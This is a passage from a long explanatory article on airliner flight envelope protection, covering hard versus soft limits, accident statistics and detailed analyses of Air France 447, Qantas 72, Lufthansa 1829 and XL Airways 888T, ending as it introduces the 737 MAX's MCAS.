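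Rogers accepts much of this. He says fly-by-wire might have prevented the 1995 crash of American Airlines Flight 965, a conventionally controlled Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. According to the accident report, the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point of impact if the pilots had held it perfectly at the stick-shaker angle.

The committee's pilots still preferred the 777's soft limits. They called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility that a pilot might need performance that hard limits would prevent. ALPA is a pilots' union with an interest in pilots' authority, so its finding that the A330 gave more consistent results is more credible than its preference. But the trials involved only one aircraft of each type. The pilots were also evaluating the aircraft and knew that the manoeuvre was coming, so they were less likely to freeze or pull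 the wrong way than a surprised airline crew.

The trials also uncovered a training problem. No US airline was following Airbus's full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. Their pilots instead used a technique meant for aircraft that could not survive an immediate pull, even though the Airbus aircraft were built for one, so the airlines lost most of the benefit of the hard limit while still accepting its restrictions.

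### Limits that adapt, with forces on the stick

Later research has tried to combine hard limits with the physical cues of a soft limit. *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system, developed at the German aerospace centre DLR and Delft University of Technology. An ordinary Airbus sidestick gives no special resistance at the edge of the envelope, but this system's sidestick uses motors to push back, so pilots can feel a limit as they could on a 777.

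The limits themselves also change during the flight. The maximum angle of attack on current airliners depends on the flap setting but not on ice or damage, although either can lower the angle at which the wing really stalls. The Delft system estimates the aircraft's actual lift in flight and recalculates its minimum speed as:

V_min = √( 2·n·W / ( ρ₀·S·(C_Lmax − ΔC_Lmax) ) )

This is the standard stall formula, using sea-level air density ρ₀ because the result is an indicated speed. It subtracts ΔC_Lmax to allow for uncertainty about the wing's maximum lift. If ice reduces that lift by 20%, the minimum speed rises by about 12%. An aircraft that normally stalls at 130 knots would then stall at 145, and the software would raise its limit to match.

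In an earlier version of the same paper, Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016) describe a controller that enforces limits on angle of attack and load factor, both of which the pilot also feels on the stick. The controller also enforces the bank angle limit, which the display shows, but the stick gives no extra force for it. The steepest possible climb and descent appear only on the display.

Airline crews flew difficult approaches and landings with the system in Delft's motion simulator, modelled on an A320. The researchers report that it supported the crews significantly and helped them avoid losing control. However, this design combines the stick forces with hard limits on the same quantities, so the result does not show that force alone would hold back a pilot who reacts like the captain of Flight 3407, whose stick pusher was already applying plenty of force. A pilot can feel from the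 forces that a limit is active, which Sullenberger did not know in the last seconds above the Hudson.

An adaptive limit also needs more information than a fixed one. If the software underestimates the wing's lift, it will restrict a healthy aircraft, and if it overestimates it, the aircraft can stall inside its supposed limits. The 2016 version dealt with gusts by assuming that the aircraft could measure the wind ahead, perhaps with a laser. Ordinary airliners cannot measure the wind ahead.

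### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Simulators and test flights involve few pilots, whereas airlines made about 35 million jet flights in 2025. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets and a few others into four generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and computerised navigation. The fourth, from 1988, has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. Loss of control in flight was the most common cause of fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025, and its rate differed sharply between these two generations.

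| Accidents per million flights, ten-year average to 2025 | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal accidents | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Fatal loss of control in flight | 0.06 | 0 |
| Fatal flight into terrain under control | 0.01 | 0 |
| All accidents that destroyed the aircraft | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Luck is unlikely to explain why fourth-generation aircraft had no fatal loss-of-control accidents over the ten years. They made about 21 million flights in 2025. At the third generation's rate, they would have had roughly one such accident that year and several over the decade.

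Airbus also gives a more widely quoted figure, a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents in the fourth generation than in the third. This figure averages over each generation's whole service life, so it includes third-generation accidents from the early 1980s, when training and air traffic control were also different. The ten-year comparison is fairer because it covers the same period for both generations.

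Even in the same period, third- and fourth-generation aircraft differ in more than their flight controls. The fourth generation's lifetime rate of fatal runway excursions (when an aircraft runs off the runway) is 60% lower than the third's. Limits on angle of attack and bank do little to keep an aircraft on a runway, so other differences must have contributed. For example, some newer Airbus aircraft have a system that warns of an overrun, and airlines that buy new aircraft may have more money for training and maintenance. The same advantages presumably account for part of the reduction in loss-of-control accidents.

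Airbus counts an accident as loss of control only if a system or component failure was not the main cause, so an accident that begins with a faulty sensor can fall into another category, even if the fault disabled the protection or made it act wrongly. Airbus also leaves out accidents that investigators have not yet classified, including the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787 that killed 260 people. Airbus says the crash followed a loss of engine thrust, so leaving it out probably does not affect the loss-of-control figures.

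Even splitting the fourth generation by manufacturer would not settle whether hard or soft limits work better. Airbus aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, leaving about 4.4 million for all other manufacturers. Besides flights by the 777 and 787, that total includes flights by Embraer's E-Jets, whose fly-by-wire design Niedermeier and Lambregts describe as simple, with little or no added stability. At the third generation's rate, the non-Airbus aircraft together would have a fatal loss of control about once every four years. If Boeing's soft limits were half as effective as Airbus's hard ones, it could take decades for the accident record to show the difference.

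Data from a single year are even less informative. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that the airline trade association IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, a year in which older jets without envelope protection made about 14 million flights.

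## Air France 447 and the loss of protection

Airbus's record of no fatal loss-of-control accidents covers only the ten years to 2025. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at about 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA, the engines and control surfaces responded correctly to the crew throughout. But ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes for about a minute, leaving the flight computers without a reliable airspeed. The computers had therefore switched from normal law, in which the pilots could not have stalled the aircraft, to a control law with no angle of attack protection.

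### How the computers choose an airspeed

An A330 has three pitot tubes, which supply three separate sets of air data: the captain's, the first officer's and a standby. The flight control computers compare the three airspeeds as follows:

1. While all three are close together, the computers use the middle value.
2. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and use the average of the remaining two.
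3. If those two then differ too much, they reject both and switch to alternate 2 law.

This works well when one tube fails. If the readings are 272, 270 and 97 knots, the computers discard the 97. But if two tubes block at once and the readings are 272, 97 and 95 knots, the middle value is 97 and the correct reading is the outlier.

Under a separate check for that case, the computers also switch to alternate 2 law if the airspeed chosen by the vote falls by more than 30 knots in one second. An airliner would have to brake at about 1.6 g to slow down that quickly, so the fault is almost certainly in the measurement. On Flight 447, the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings both collapsed within about a second and a half, while the standby reading stayed correct for roughly two seconds more. The check then took the aircraft out of normal law.

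The vanes that measure angle of attack were still working. However, the angle at which the A330's wing approaches a stall gets smaller as the Mach number rises, and the computers use pitot tube measurements to calculate the Mach number. Without the Mach number, they could not calculate the maximum safe angle.

### What each control law keeps

| Control law | Fore-and-aft stick commands | Sideways stick commands | Protections that remain |
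|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Roll rate | All: load factor, pitch, bank, high speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Roll rate | Load factor, and sometimes weaker protection at high and low speed |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Surface positions | Load factor, and sometimes weaker protection at high and low speed |
| Alternate 2B | Load factor | Surface positions | Load factor only |
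| Direct | Surface positions | Surface positions | None |

Alternate 2B is the version of alternate 2 used when the computers have rejected all three sets of air data, as they did on Flight 447. The cockpit message for any alternate law reads "PROT LOST", so it does not show the crew which protections remain.

In alternate and direct law, a stall warning replaces angle of attack protection, so the hard limit becomes advisory. A synthetic voice calls "stall, stall", followed by a sound like a cricket. Normally the airspeed display also marks the speed at which the warning will start, but this mark disappears when the computers reject the air data. The A330 does not show its pilots the angle of attack directly.

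In alternate 2B law, as in normal law, the pilot cannot feel a loss of speed through the stick. Normal law makes up for this at low speed with angle of attack protection, which alternate 2B lacks.

### From cruise to the sea

At about 2:02 a.m. UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots flew on through a belt of tropical storms. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 807 hours on the type, and his colleague had 4,479. The turbulence was light. They turned 12° to the left, probably to avoid storms on the radar, and slowed to about Mach 0.8.

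| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft enters alternate 2B law. A gust rolls it to the right. The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds for about a second, and again briefly three seconds later. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot calls out the loss of airspeed and the change of control law. The nose rises to 11°, and the aircraft climbs at up to 7,000 feet per minute. |
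| 2:10:36 | The left-hand display shows a correct airspeed again, 223 knots. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and still climbing, although the other copilot has asked the pilot flying several times to descend. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls back. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three airspeeds agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16°. |
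| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40°. |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down, and the stall warning, which had stopped, comes back. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The aircraft lost speed as it climbed. If an A330 at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 climbs 3,000 feet with thrust just balancing drag, its indicated airspeed falls from 272 knots to about 206. Flight 447 began with less thrust than that. When it slowed to Mach 0.8, the automatic thrust system reduced the engines to 84% of their rated fan speed, while level flight required 95%. The system then disconnected and locked the thrust at the lower setting for about 13 seconds, until the pilot flying released it.

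Load factor protection, the one hard limit that remained, did not intervene because it acts at 2.5 g and the pilot flying never pulled more than 1.6 g. The automatic trim followed his inputs and moved the horizontal stabiliser from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there. Airbus has a control law for abnormal attitudes that stops this trimming. But with the air data rejected, only extreme attitudes, such as a bank of more than 125°, could trigger it, and the aircraft never reached one.

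In the last recorded second, the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute (about 108 knots) and moving forward at 107 knots, so it was travelling downwards at about 45°. Its nose was 16° above the horizon. If wind is ignored, the air was meeting it from about 60° below where its nose pointed. A pilot who looked only at the attitude display might have thought the aircraft was climbing.

### The stall warning that stopped

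At Mach 0.8, an A330 normally cruises about 1.5° below the angle of attack that sets off the stall warning. Increasing the angle of attack by 1° means losing about 25 knots in cruise but only 5 knots on approach, where crews usually practise stalls.

The stall warning's threshold depends on the Mach number. When all three pitot tubes were blocked, the calculated Mach number dropped and the threshold jumped to about 10°, well above the aircraft's actual angle of attack. According to the BEA, this probably cut short the first warnings. The crew heard a little over one second of warning, when correct data would have given them about five. Around then, the pilot not flying asked what the sound was.

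A different feature silenced the stall warning during the descent. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack readings as invalid and switch the warning off. Airbus included this rule because the vanes that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to line up properly, and could otherwise cause false alarms. Flight 447 was moving far faster than 60 knots, but it was so deeply stalled that air struck its forward-facing pitot tubes from more than 40° below. The tubes therefore measured too little pressure, and the resulting low airspeed readings caused the computers to switch the warning off.

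When the pilot flying pushed the nose down at about 2:12:17, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid and the stall warning returned. The correct action had triggered a warning that was silent while the aircraft was more deeply stalled. The warning returned ten times after 2:11:45, but BEA linked two of those returns to nose-up inputs, so they were not always misleading.

The 60-knot rule also does not explain how the aircraft entered the stall, because the stall warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds before the rule silenced it. The rule hindered the captain most, because he returned just as the continuous warning ended and had not seen the climb. The BEA considers that the warning's repeated starts and stops confused his analysis. It thought that already by 2:12, only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

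### The flight director bars

The flight director is a pair of crossed bars on each pilot's main display. The bars show which way to pitch and roll, and a pilot who keeps them centred follows the path the computers have calculated. The bars disappear when fewer than two sets of air data are valid. They return automatically about a second after two sets agree, unless the crew has switched them off. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching them off, but the crew of Flight 447 never began that procedure.

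The flight director bars disappeared and returned several times. By 2:10:26 their target had changed from the cruising altitude to a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the aircraft's actual rate of climb at that moment. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, while the stall warning sounded for all but a few seconds. The slowing aircraft could not sustain that climb, so following the bars meant raising the nose further, to about 12.5°.

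The BEA thinks the flight director bars probably influenced the pilot flying, partly because the 12.5° pitch they indicated is also the pitch that pilots learn to hold after a stall warning at take-off. The bars may explain why he did not lower the nose enough once the stall warning sounded, but not the original climb, which had begun before they indicated one.

Airbus let the flight director bars come back automatically but required a pilot to re-engage the autopilot with a button. Angle of attack protection did not come back. All three airspeeds agreed from about 2:11:06 until the depth of the stall made them invalid, yet the aircraft stayed in alternate 2B law until it hit the sea. If normal law had returned at 2:11:06, it would have commanded a lower angle of attack whatever the pilot did with the stick.

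A good reason not to restore a hard limit so readily is that two pitot tubes with similar blockages can give matching readings that are both too low. The BEA warns that an autopilot re-engaged on such readings could move the controls in ways unsuited to the aircraft's real speed. The flight director poses a similar risk, because a confused pilot may follow its commands just as closely.

### Whether another crew would have crashed

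The pilot flying's inputs were the most direct cause of the stall. BEA simulated the first 54 seconds and found that without those inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The loss of protection therefore did not endanger the aircraft by itself, but it allowed the pilot's mistake to cause a stall that normal law would have prevented.

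Investigators asked whether another crew would have responded as the pilots of Flight 447 did. The 13 earlier cases of lost airspeed on A330s and A340s suggest that most would not have climbed into a stall. Those crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, except for five that descended deliberately after a stall warning. But the pilots of Flight 447 behaved much like other crews in two respects. None of the 13 crews applied the unreliable airspeed procedure, and many crews in similar events thought the stall warning did not fit their situation.

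In November 2003, an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to disaster when ice blocked at least two of its pitot tubes at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them with the stick all the way back. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they responded by pushing the nose down hard. Over four minutes the load factor swung between 1.96 and −0.26 g, but the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The TAM pilots had reacted to a surprise by pulling up violently, as happened on Flight 447, but they survived because they believed the stall warning.

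The BEA could not establish why the pilot flying kept pulling back on the sidestick. The blocked pitot tubes had made his altimeter show a false loss of about 300 feet, which he may have tried to correct. He had also wanted for some time to climb out of the cloud.

He may also have feared flying too fast. One cockpit message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and when a tube cleared, its reading suddenly recovered, so the display showed the aircraft accelerating. At about 2:11:42 he said he had the impression of having speed, pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes.

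The aircraft's shaking probably strengthened that impression. Pilots learn that buffeting can come from a stall or from excessive speed. On an A330 it comes only from a stall, and even test pilots have never reached high-speed buffet in one. At a training conference in December 2008, Airbus warned airlines that pilots might confuse the two, but did not mention that its fly-by-wire aircraft do not experience high-speed buffet.

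### Training and displays that assumed protection

The hard limits had also influenced what pilots learned. An Airbus training manual stated that the protections made it unnecessary to train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes. That is reasonable only if the protections are always available. BEA suggests that the pilot flying may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, in which case a stall warning would have made no sense to him.

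Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their stall exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, and they knew when to expect the warning. A simulator could not have reproduced the fully developed stall that followed, because manufacturers supply simulator data only for the known flight envelope.

The crew got little help from the cockpit in diagnosing a fairly simple fault. The check that ended normal law is designed to detect the effects of icing in several pitot tubes, but no message indicated that airspeed was unreliable. Instead, the crew saw a list of consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. No messages had appeared during their most recent simulator exercise on lost airspeed.

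An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning. BEA cites research in which people under heavy workload stop noticing sounds, especially sounds that conflict with what they see. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, so investigators could not tell whether they had heard and dismissed it or had not noticed it. The pilot who was not flying also could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the sidestick.

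### Earlier warnings about the probes

Reports of the probes' weakness spread slowly. Airlines had reported 16 incidents to Airbus since 2005, and the stall warning had sounded in six of them. Airbus found that its systems had worked as designed, and under the "major" classification it did not have to notify the regulator. EASA learned of two new cases only in September 2008, when the French regulator forwarded a letter from the head of the airline Air Caraïbes, who had decided to replace the probes on all his A330s.

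In its first service bulletin on the newer Thales probe, Airbus recommended it partly for better performance in severe icing. The company removed that claim in November 2008, three months before Thales's tests supported it. Changing the probes might have made a loss of airspeed data less likely, but Australia's A330 incident near Guam showed that it would not have ruled one out.

The "major" classification was the weakest part of the safety case because it relied on a procedure that crews in the earlier incidents had not used. The BEA also points out that diagnosing the fault depended on steadying the aircraft. Once the pilots had lost control of the flight path, they could no longer think clearly enough to find the procedure.

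### The manslaughter verdicts

In 2023, a French lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter, finding that both had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. The Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026, after an eight-week trial. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

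Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. At the first trial, the prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they changed their position for the appeal. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reports that they focused on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier incidents.

Both companies have consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court on points of law. Air France did not immediately react. Lawyers told CNA that further appeals could take years.

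The appeal court's wording goes further than the accident investigation, which was not meant to assign blame and lists the pilots' inputs among the events that led to the crash. Still, Judge Madec's reasoning fits the evidence from earlier flights better than the companies' defence does. Pilot error alone cannot explain why so many other crews ignored the same procedure and distrusted the same warning. Unlike the individual pilots, the manufacturer and the airline could have noticed that pattern.

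### The recommendations and a second stall

The BEA issued 41 recommendations on subjects from pilot training to sea rescue. It asked regulators to require regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. It also called for a review of how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds and how the flight director bars reappear automatically. It asked regulators to consider giving pilots a visual stall warning and an angle of attack display.

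These changes would mostly improve the advisory limit that remains after the hard limit is lost. They would leave the reversion logic largely unchanged, so they depend on crews responding well to a warning they may never have heard outside a simulator.

On 28 December 2014, AirAsia Flight 8501, an Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya in Indonesia to Singapore, also stalled in alternate law. It fell into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people on board. Indonesian investigators traced the accident to a cracked solder joint in the system that limits rudder movement, rather than to failed pitot tubes. The crack caused repeated fault messages, and after the fourth, the crew apparently reset the circuit breakers of two flight computers. This disconnected the autopilot and put the aircraft into alternate law. The aircraft rolled more than 50° to the left, and the copilot then pulled it up into a stall.

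Better probes would not have prevented the Flight 8501 accident. On both that flight and Air France 447, an aircraft that was still flyable lost its autopilot and its hard limit against stalling at the same moment, and a surprised pilot pulled back on the sidestick. In normal law, the same input would not have stalled either aircraft.

### Airspeed from the angle of attack

Engineers can reduce the number of such handovers by giving the computers a way to calculate airspeed without pitot tubes. The stall formula gives the speed at any angle of attack if the wing's current lift coefficient replaces the maximum one. Accelerometers measure the load factor, and the computers estimate the weight from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The vanes measure the angle of attack, which the computers use to look up the lift coefficient. The result is close to the speed a working airspeed indicator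 would show.

Airbus's Back-Up Speed Scale, an option on the A330, uses the angle of attack to show whether the aircraft is too slow or too fast. When the crew switches off all three sets of air data, the scale's coloured bands replace the airspeed on the display. Later designs such as the A350 calculate a backup speed and display it automatically.

The method is less accurate in cruise. By the BEA's figures, a vane error of 1° would shift the calculated speed by about 5 knots on approach but by 25 knots at cruising altitude. This fits Airbus's instruction not to use the Back-Up Speed Scale above 25,000 feet, well below the altitude at which Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings.

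A backup display also does not restore the hard limit. An A330 with its air data switched off remains in alternate law, so the pilot has better information but can still stall the aircraft. Angle of attack protection would require a Mach number reliable enough to set the maximum angle. The computers could calculate one from the backup speed, or assume the highest Mach number the aircraft might be flying at and apply the strictest limit. The second option is simple and would have suited Flight 447 in cruise. On a slow aircraft near the ground, however, it would prevent the pilot from using much of the wing's lift, possibly when it was needed to avoid an obstacle.

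Either solution makes the angle-of-attack vanes more important. The vanes on Flight 447 gave usable readings until the aircraft was deep in the stall, although one responded more slowly than the other two. If a vane sticks at a high angle and the computers accept its reading, the protection will push the nose down on an aircraft that is flying normally.

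## Protections that acted on false sensor data

Eight months before the loss of Air France 447, false angle-of-attack readings caused the flight computers on another A330 to suddenly move its elevators 10° nose-down. The aircraft, Qantas Flight 72, was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear air on 7 October 2008, carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The load factor fell to −0.8 g, which threw people not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, more gently.

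### Qantas 72 and the 1.2-second gap

According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the fault began in one of the aircraft's three air data units. Its processor sometimes sent the flight computers the value of another quantity labelled as angle of attack. The unit did not mark these readings as invalid. They appeared as brief spikes of about 50°, while the true angle was about 2°.

For most quantities, an A330's computers simply use the middle one of three readings. Angle of attack is harder because vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, vanes 2 and 3 can both be wrong by a similar amount and make the correct vane look like the faulty one. This happened during an A340 test flight in December 1991. Airbus then redesigned the method, which worked as follows:

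1. The computers normally used the average of vanes 1 and 2.
2. Twenty-five times a second, they compared the readings with the middle value of the three.
3. If vane 1 or 2 strayed too far from it, they ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
5. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average of vanes 1 and 2 without comparing it with anything, and then resumed the normal checks.

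The last step could let a spike through. A spike shorter than one second started the 1.2-second hold without causing the computers to reject the unit. If another spike was present when the hold ended, the computers accepted it. On Flight 72, they averaged a spike of 50.6° with a correct reading of 2.3° and got about 26°. A limit on how fast the value could change, meant to smooth out sudden jumps, then slowed its return to the correct figure.

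Angle of attack protection contributed 4° of the elevator movement. The other 6° came from a function that counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high Mach numbers. A larger spike would have done less harm, because a measured angle of attack above 30° takes the aircraft out of normal law, which removes the 4° contributed by angle of attack protection.

Having several computers did not help much. Each has two channels that make the same calculation and compare results. The channels had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments, so their results differed and the first computer gave up control of the elevators, but the aircraft had already pitched down. The computer that took over used the same method and commanded the second pitch-down. The aircraft changed to alternate law only around then.

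The crew had two minutes between the first false data and the first pitch-down. They could have prevented it by switching off the air data from the faulty unit, but they received no message instructing them to. They were dealing with false stall and overspeed warnings and a stream of cautions, none of which indicated a danger to the flight controls. The ATSB thought no crew could reasonably be expected to find the right switch in that time. By the time the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, Airbus had issued a procedure, and the crew switched the unit off within 28 seconds.

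During certification, Airbus had recognised that a false high reading could cause a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. It classified this as "hazardous" and aimed for fewer than one case per billion flight hours. Its analysis found that this could happen only if two air data units were wrong at the same time. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure, so Airbus had little reason to look for them. The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the gap by testing all kinds of input in each mode of the method, especially in the transitions between modes.

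The accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours. That is a rate of 3.6 per 100 million hours, though a single event is too little evidence to establish a rate. The ATSB points out that this figure is within the range certification guidance allows for a hazardous failure. It is also about 36 times Airbus's own target.

Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate. In its record of the safety issue, the ATSB (2011) accepted that false data from any one unit can no longer affect the calculation. Investigators never found what triggered the fault in the unit, though they could not confirm or rule out a high-energy particle from the atmosphere. Airbus later suspected solar radiation when a JetBlue A320 pitched down in 2025.

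### Lufthansa 1829 and the frozen vanes

The new method protects an A330 against one faulty unit. On 5 November 2014, two vanes failed together on Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. Both vanes stopped moving at about 19,500 feet, where the air was −35°C, according to the interim report by Germany's accident investigators (BFU, 2015). They froze at nearly the same angle, about 4.5°, because both had been pointing into the same airflow.

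A reading of 4.5° is harmless at that height and speed. But alpha-prot, the angle at which the protection takes over, gets smaller as the Mach number rises, and the aircraft was accelerating as it climbed. By Mach 0.675 alpha-prot had dropped to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. The autopilot disconnects only when the reading is 1° above alpha-prot, so the aircraft kept climbing normally.

The pilots noticed the band marking dangerously low speeds rising unusually fast on the airspeed display. The copilot disengaged the autopilot and briefly pushed the stick forward, which would have been sensible if the display had been right. With the autopilot off, angle of attack protection immediately took control of pitch.

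The protection lowers the nose until the measured angle falls to the commanded value. Because the vanes were frozen, the measured angle never fell, and the computers kept lowering the nose. Pulling the stick back helped by raising the commanded angle. At Mach 0.675 the maximum angle, alpha-max, was 5.8°, so by the simple proportional rule a half-back stick would have commanded 5.0°. This is above the frozen reading of 4.5°, so the nose would have come up. In a dive, however, the Mach number can increase, which lowers both limits further. Once alpha-max is below the frozen reading, even full back stick commands a smaller angle than the one measured, so the nose keeps dropping. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) confirms that in the worst case the pilot cannot stop the descent.

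Flight 1829 did not reach that point. Its nose dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute when the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. He levelled off at 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below the top of the climb. To stay level, he had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back.

The third vane worked throughout, but the computers used unit 3 only for comparison as long as they accepted units 1 and 2, so its correct reading had no effect on the controls. The protection had already pushed the nose down when, about a minute into the descent, the computers rejected unit 3 because it disagreed with the other two, whose vanes were frozen.

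The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook. They exchanged text messages with the airline's engineers, who first suggested checking the vane readings and, if necessary, switching off unit 3, the only good one. The crew switched it off at 08:36, saw no change and switched it back on. At 08:52 the engineers wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen, and seven minutes later the crew switched off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they now had only one source and changed to alternate law. This ended the protection 55 minutes after it had taken over. The captain no longer had to pull, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely.

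A month later, Airbus issued an emergency procedure telling crews in this situation to switch off two of the three air data units, which takes the aircraft out of normal law by depriving the computers of data. EASA made the procedure mandatory. It later ordered airlines to replace several types of vane that appeared more sensitive to bad weather, and let them remove the procedure once an aircraft had approved vanes and newer flight-control software.

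### XL Airways 888T and the protection that did not act

Two frozen vanes had already contributed to a fatal accident, on an aircraft whose angle of attack really was too high. On 27 November 2008, seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an A320 was making a test flight from Perpignan in southern France. XL Airways Germany was about to hand it over to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. FlightGlobal reports that a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of them. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that the water froze after the aircraft climbed to about 32,000 feet, stopping vanes 1 and 2 from moving.

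The crew did not know this. On the way back to Perpignan, at low altitude, they slowed down to show that angle of attack protection would keep the aircraft from stalling. The two frozen vanes still gave the small angle from cruise, so the computers did not detect the approaching stall or intervene. The stall warning still sounded because it could use the third vane. The captain applied full thrust, but during the slowdown the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. With the extra thrust, the nose rose steeply and the crew lost control. The aircraft fell into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board.

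*Hands across the sea* (2011), a conference paper from the BEA, observes that the crew of Flight 888T were demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. A pilot checking a protection allows for its possible failure by testing it high enough to recover from a stall and deciding beforehand at what speed to abandon the test. The crew slowed at about 3,000 feet and kept waiting for the computers to act. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, a summary of the accident, also cites the crew's failure to recover properly from the full stall.

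A frozen angle-of-attack vane can therefore trigger the protection wrongly at high Mach numbers, where the limit can fall below the frozen reading. On the same type of aircraft, it can also keep the protection from acting during a low-speed stall, because the limit is then well above the reading.

### Why voting fails under common causes

Three sensors are much safer than one if they fail independently. If each vane has a probability p of giving a false reading during an hour of flight, the probability that any two of the three are wrong in the same hour is about 3p². When p is 1 in 100,000, this is 3 in 10 billion, which meets the strictest certification target.

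A common cause is an event that disables several sensors together, such as a rinse with unprotected vanes. Let β be the fraction of failures that have a cause of this kind. The probability of two false readings is then roughly:

P ≈ 3p² + β·p

If just 1% of failures have a common cause, P rises to about 1 in 10 million, more than 300 times the earlier figure. Almost all of the risk then comes from common-cause failures. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor would barely reduce the risk if the same event could disable most of them.

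Airbus had used equipment manufacturers' failure analyses to calculate that two of the A330's air data units would have simultaneous errors less than once per billion flight hours. Those analyses are reasonable for internal faults, but they are unlikely to cover rinsing an aircraft with its sensors unprotected, or weather that affects every vane of the same design. After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus sent a similar emergency procedure to A330 and A340 operators.

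Regulators had also dealt with blocked vanes before then. An FAA rule replaced a 2012 directive that had given A320-family crews emergency procedures for the problem. Regulators were concerned at that time about the cone-shaped plates on which some vanes were mounted, and they required airlines to fit flat ones, which removed one common cause of blockage but not the others.

Sensors of different designs are less likely to all fail from the same cause. EASA's directive allows another manufacturer's vane in the standby position on the A320 family, but it requires Thales vanes in the captain's and first officer's positions, so the two vanes that matter most to the control laws still share a design. Different designs also offer little protection against an event such as the Perpignan rinse, which could let water into any vane.

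Computers can also check the vanes against gyroscopes and accelerometers, which supply the attitude and vertical speed and are not affected by ice on a vane. In steady flight with the wings level and no vertical wind, the angle of attack is the angle of the nose minus the angle of the flight path. When the Lufthansa captain took over, the nose was 3.5° below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute. At that speed, the flight path was about 5.5° below the horizon, so the true angle of attack was about 2°, less than half the frozen reading. The ATSB lists a comparison of pitch and angle of attack among the features that could have prevented or reduced the Qantas pitch-downs. It adds that designers have to weigh such checks against the extra complexity, which can introduce errors of its own, as the 1.2-second hold did.

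### MCAS and the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but the software involved in its two fatal accidents, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), used only one of them on each flight. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine casings produced extra lift ahead of the centre of gravity, so the pilot needed less additional force on the control column to raise the nose further. Certification rules require the force to keep increasing. Boeing corrected this with MCAS, which turned the whole horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off.

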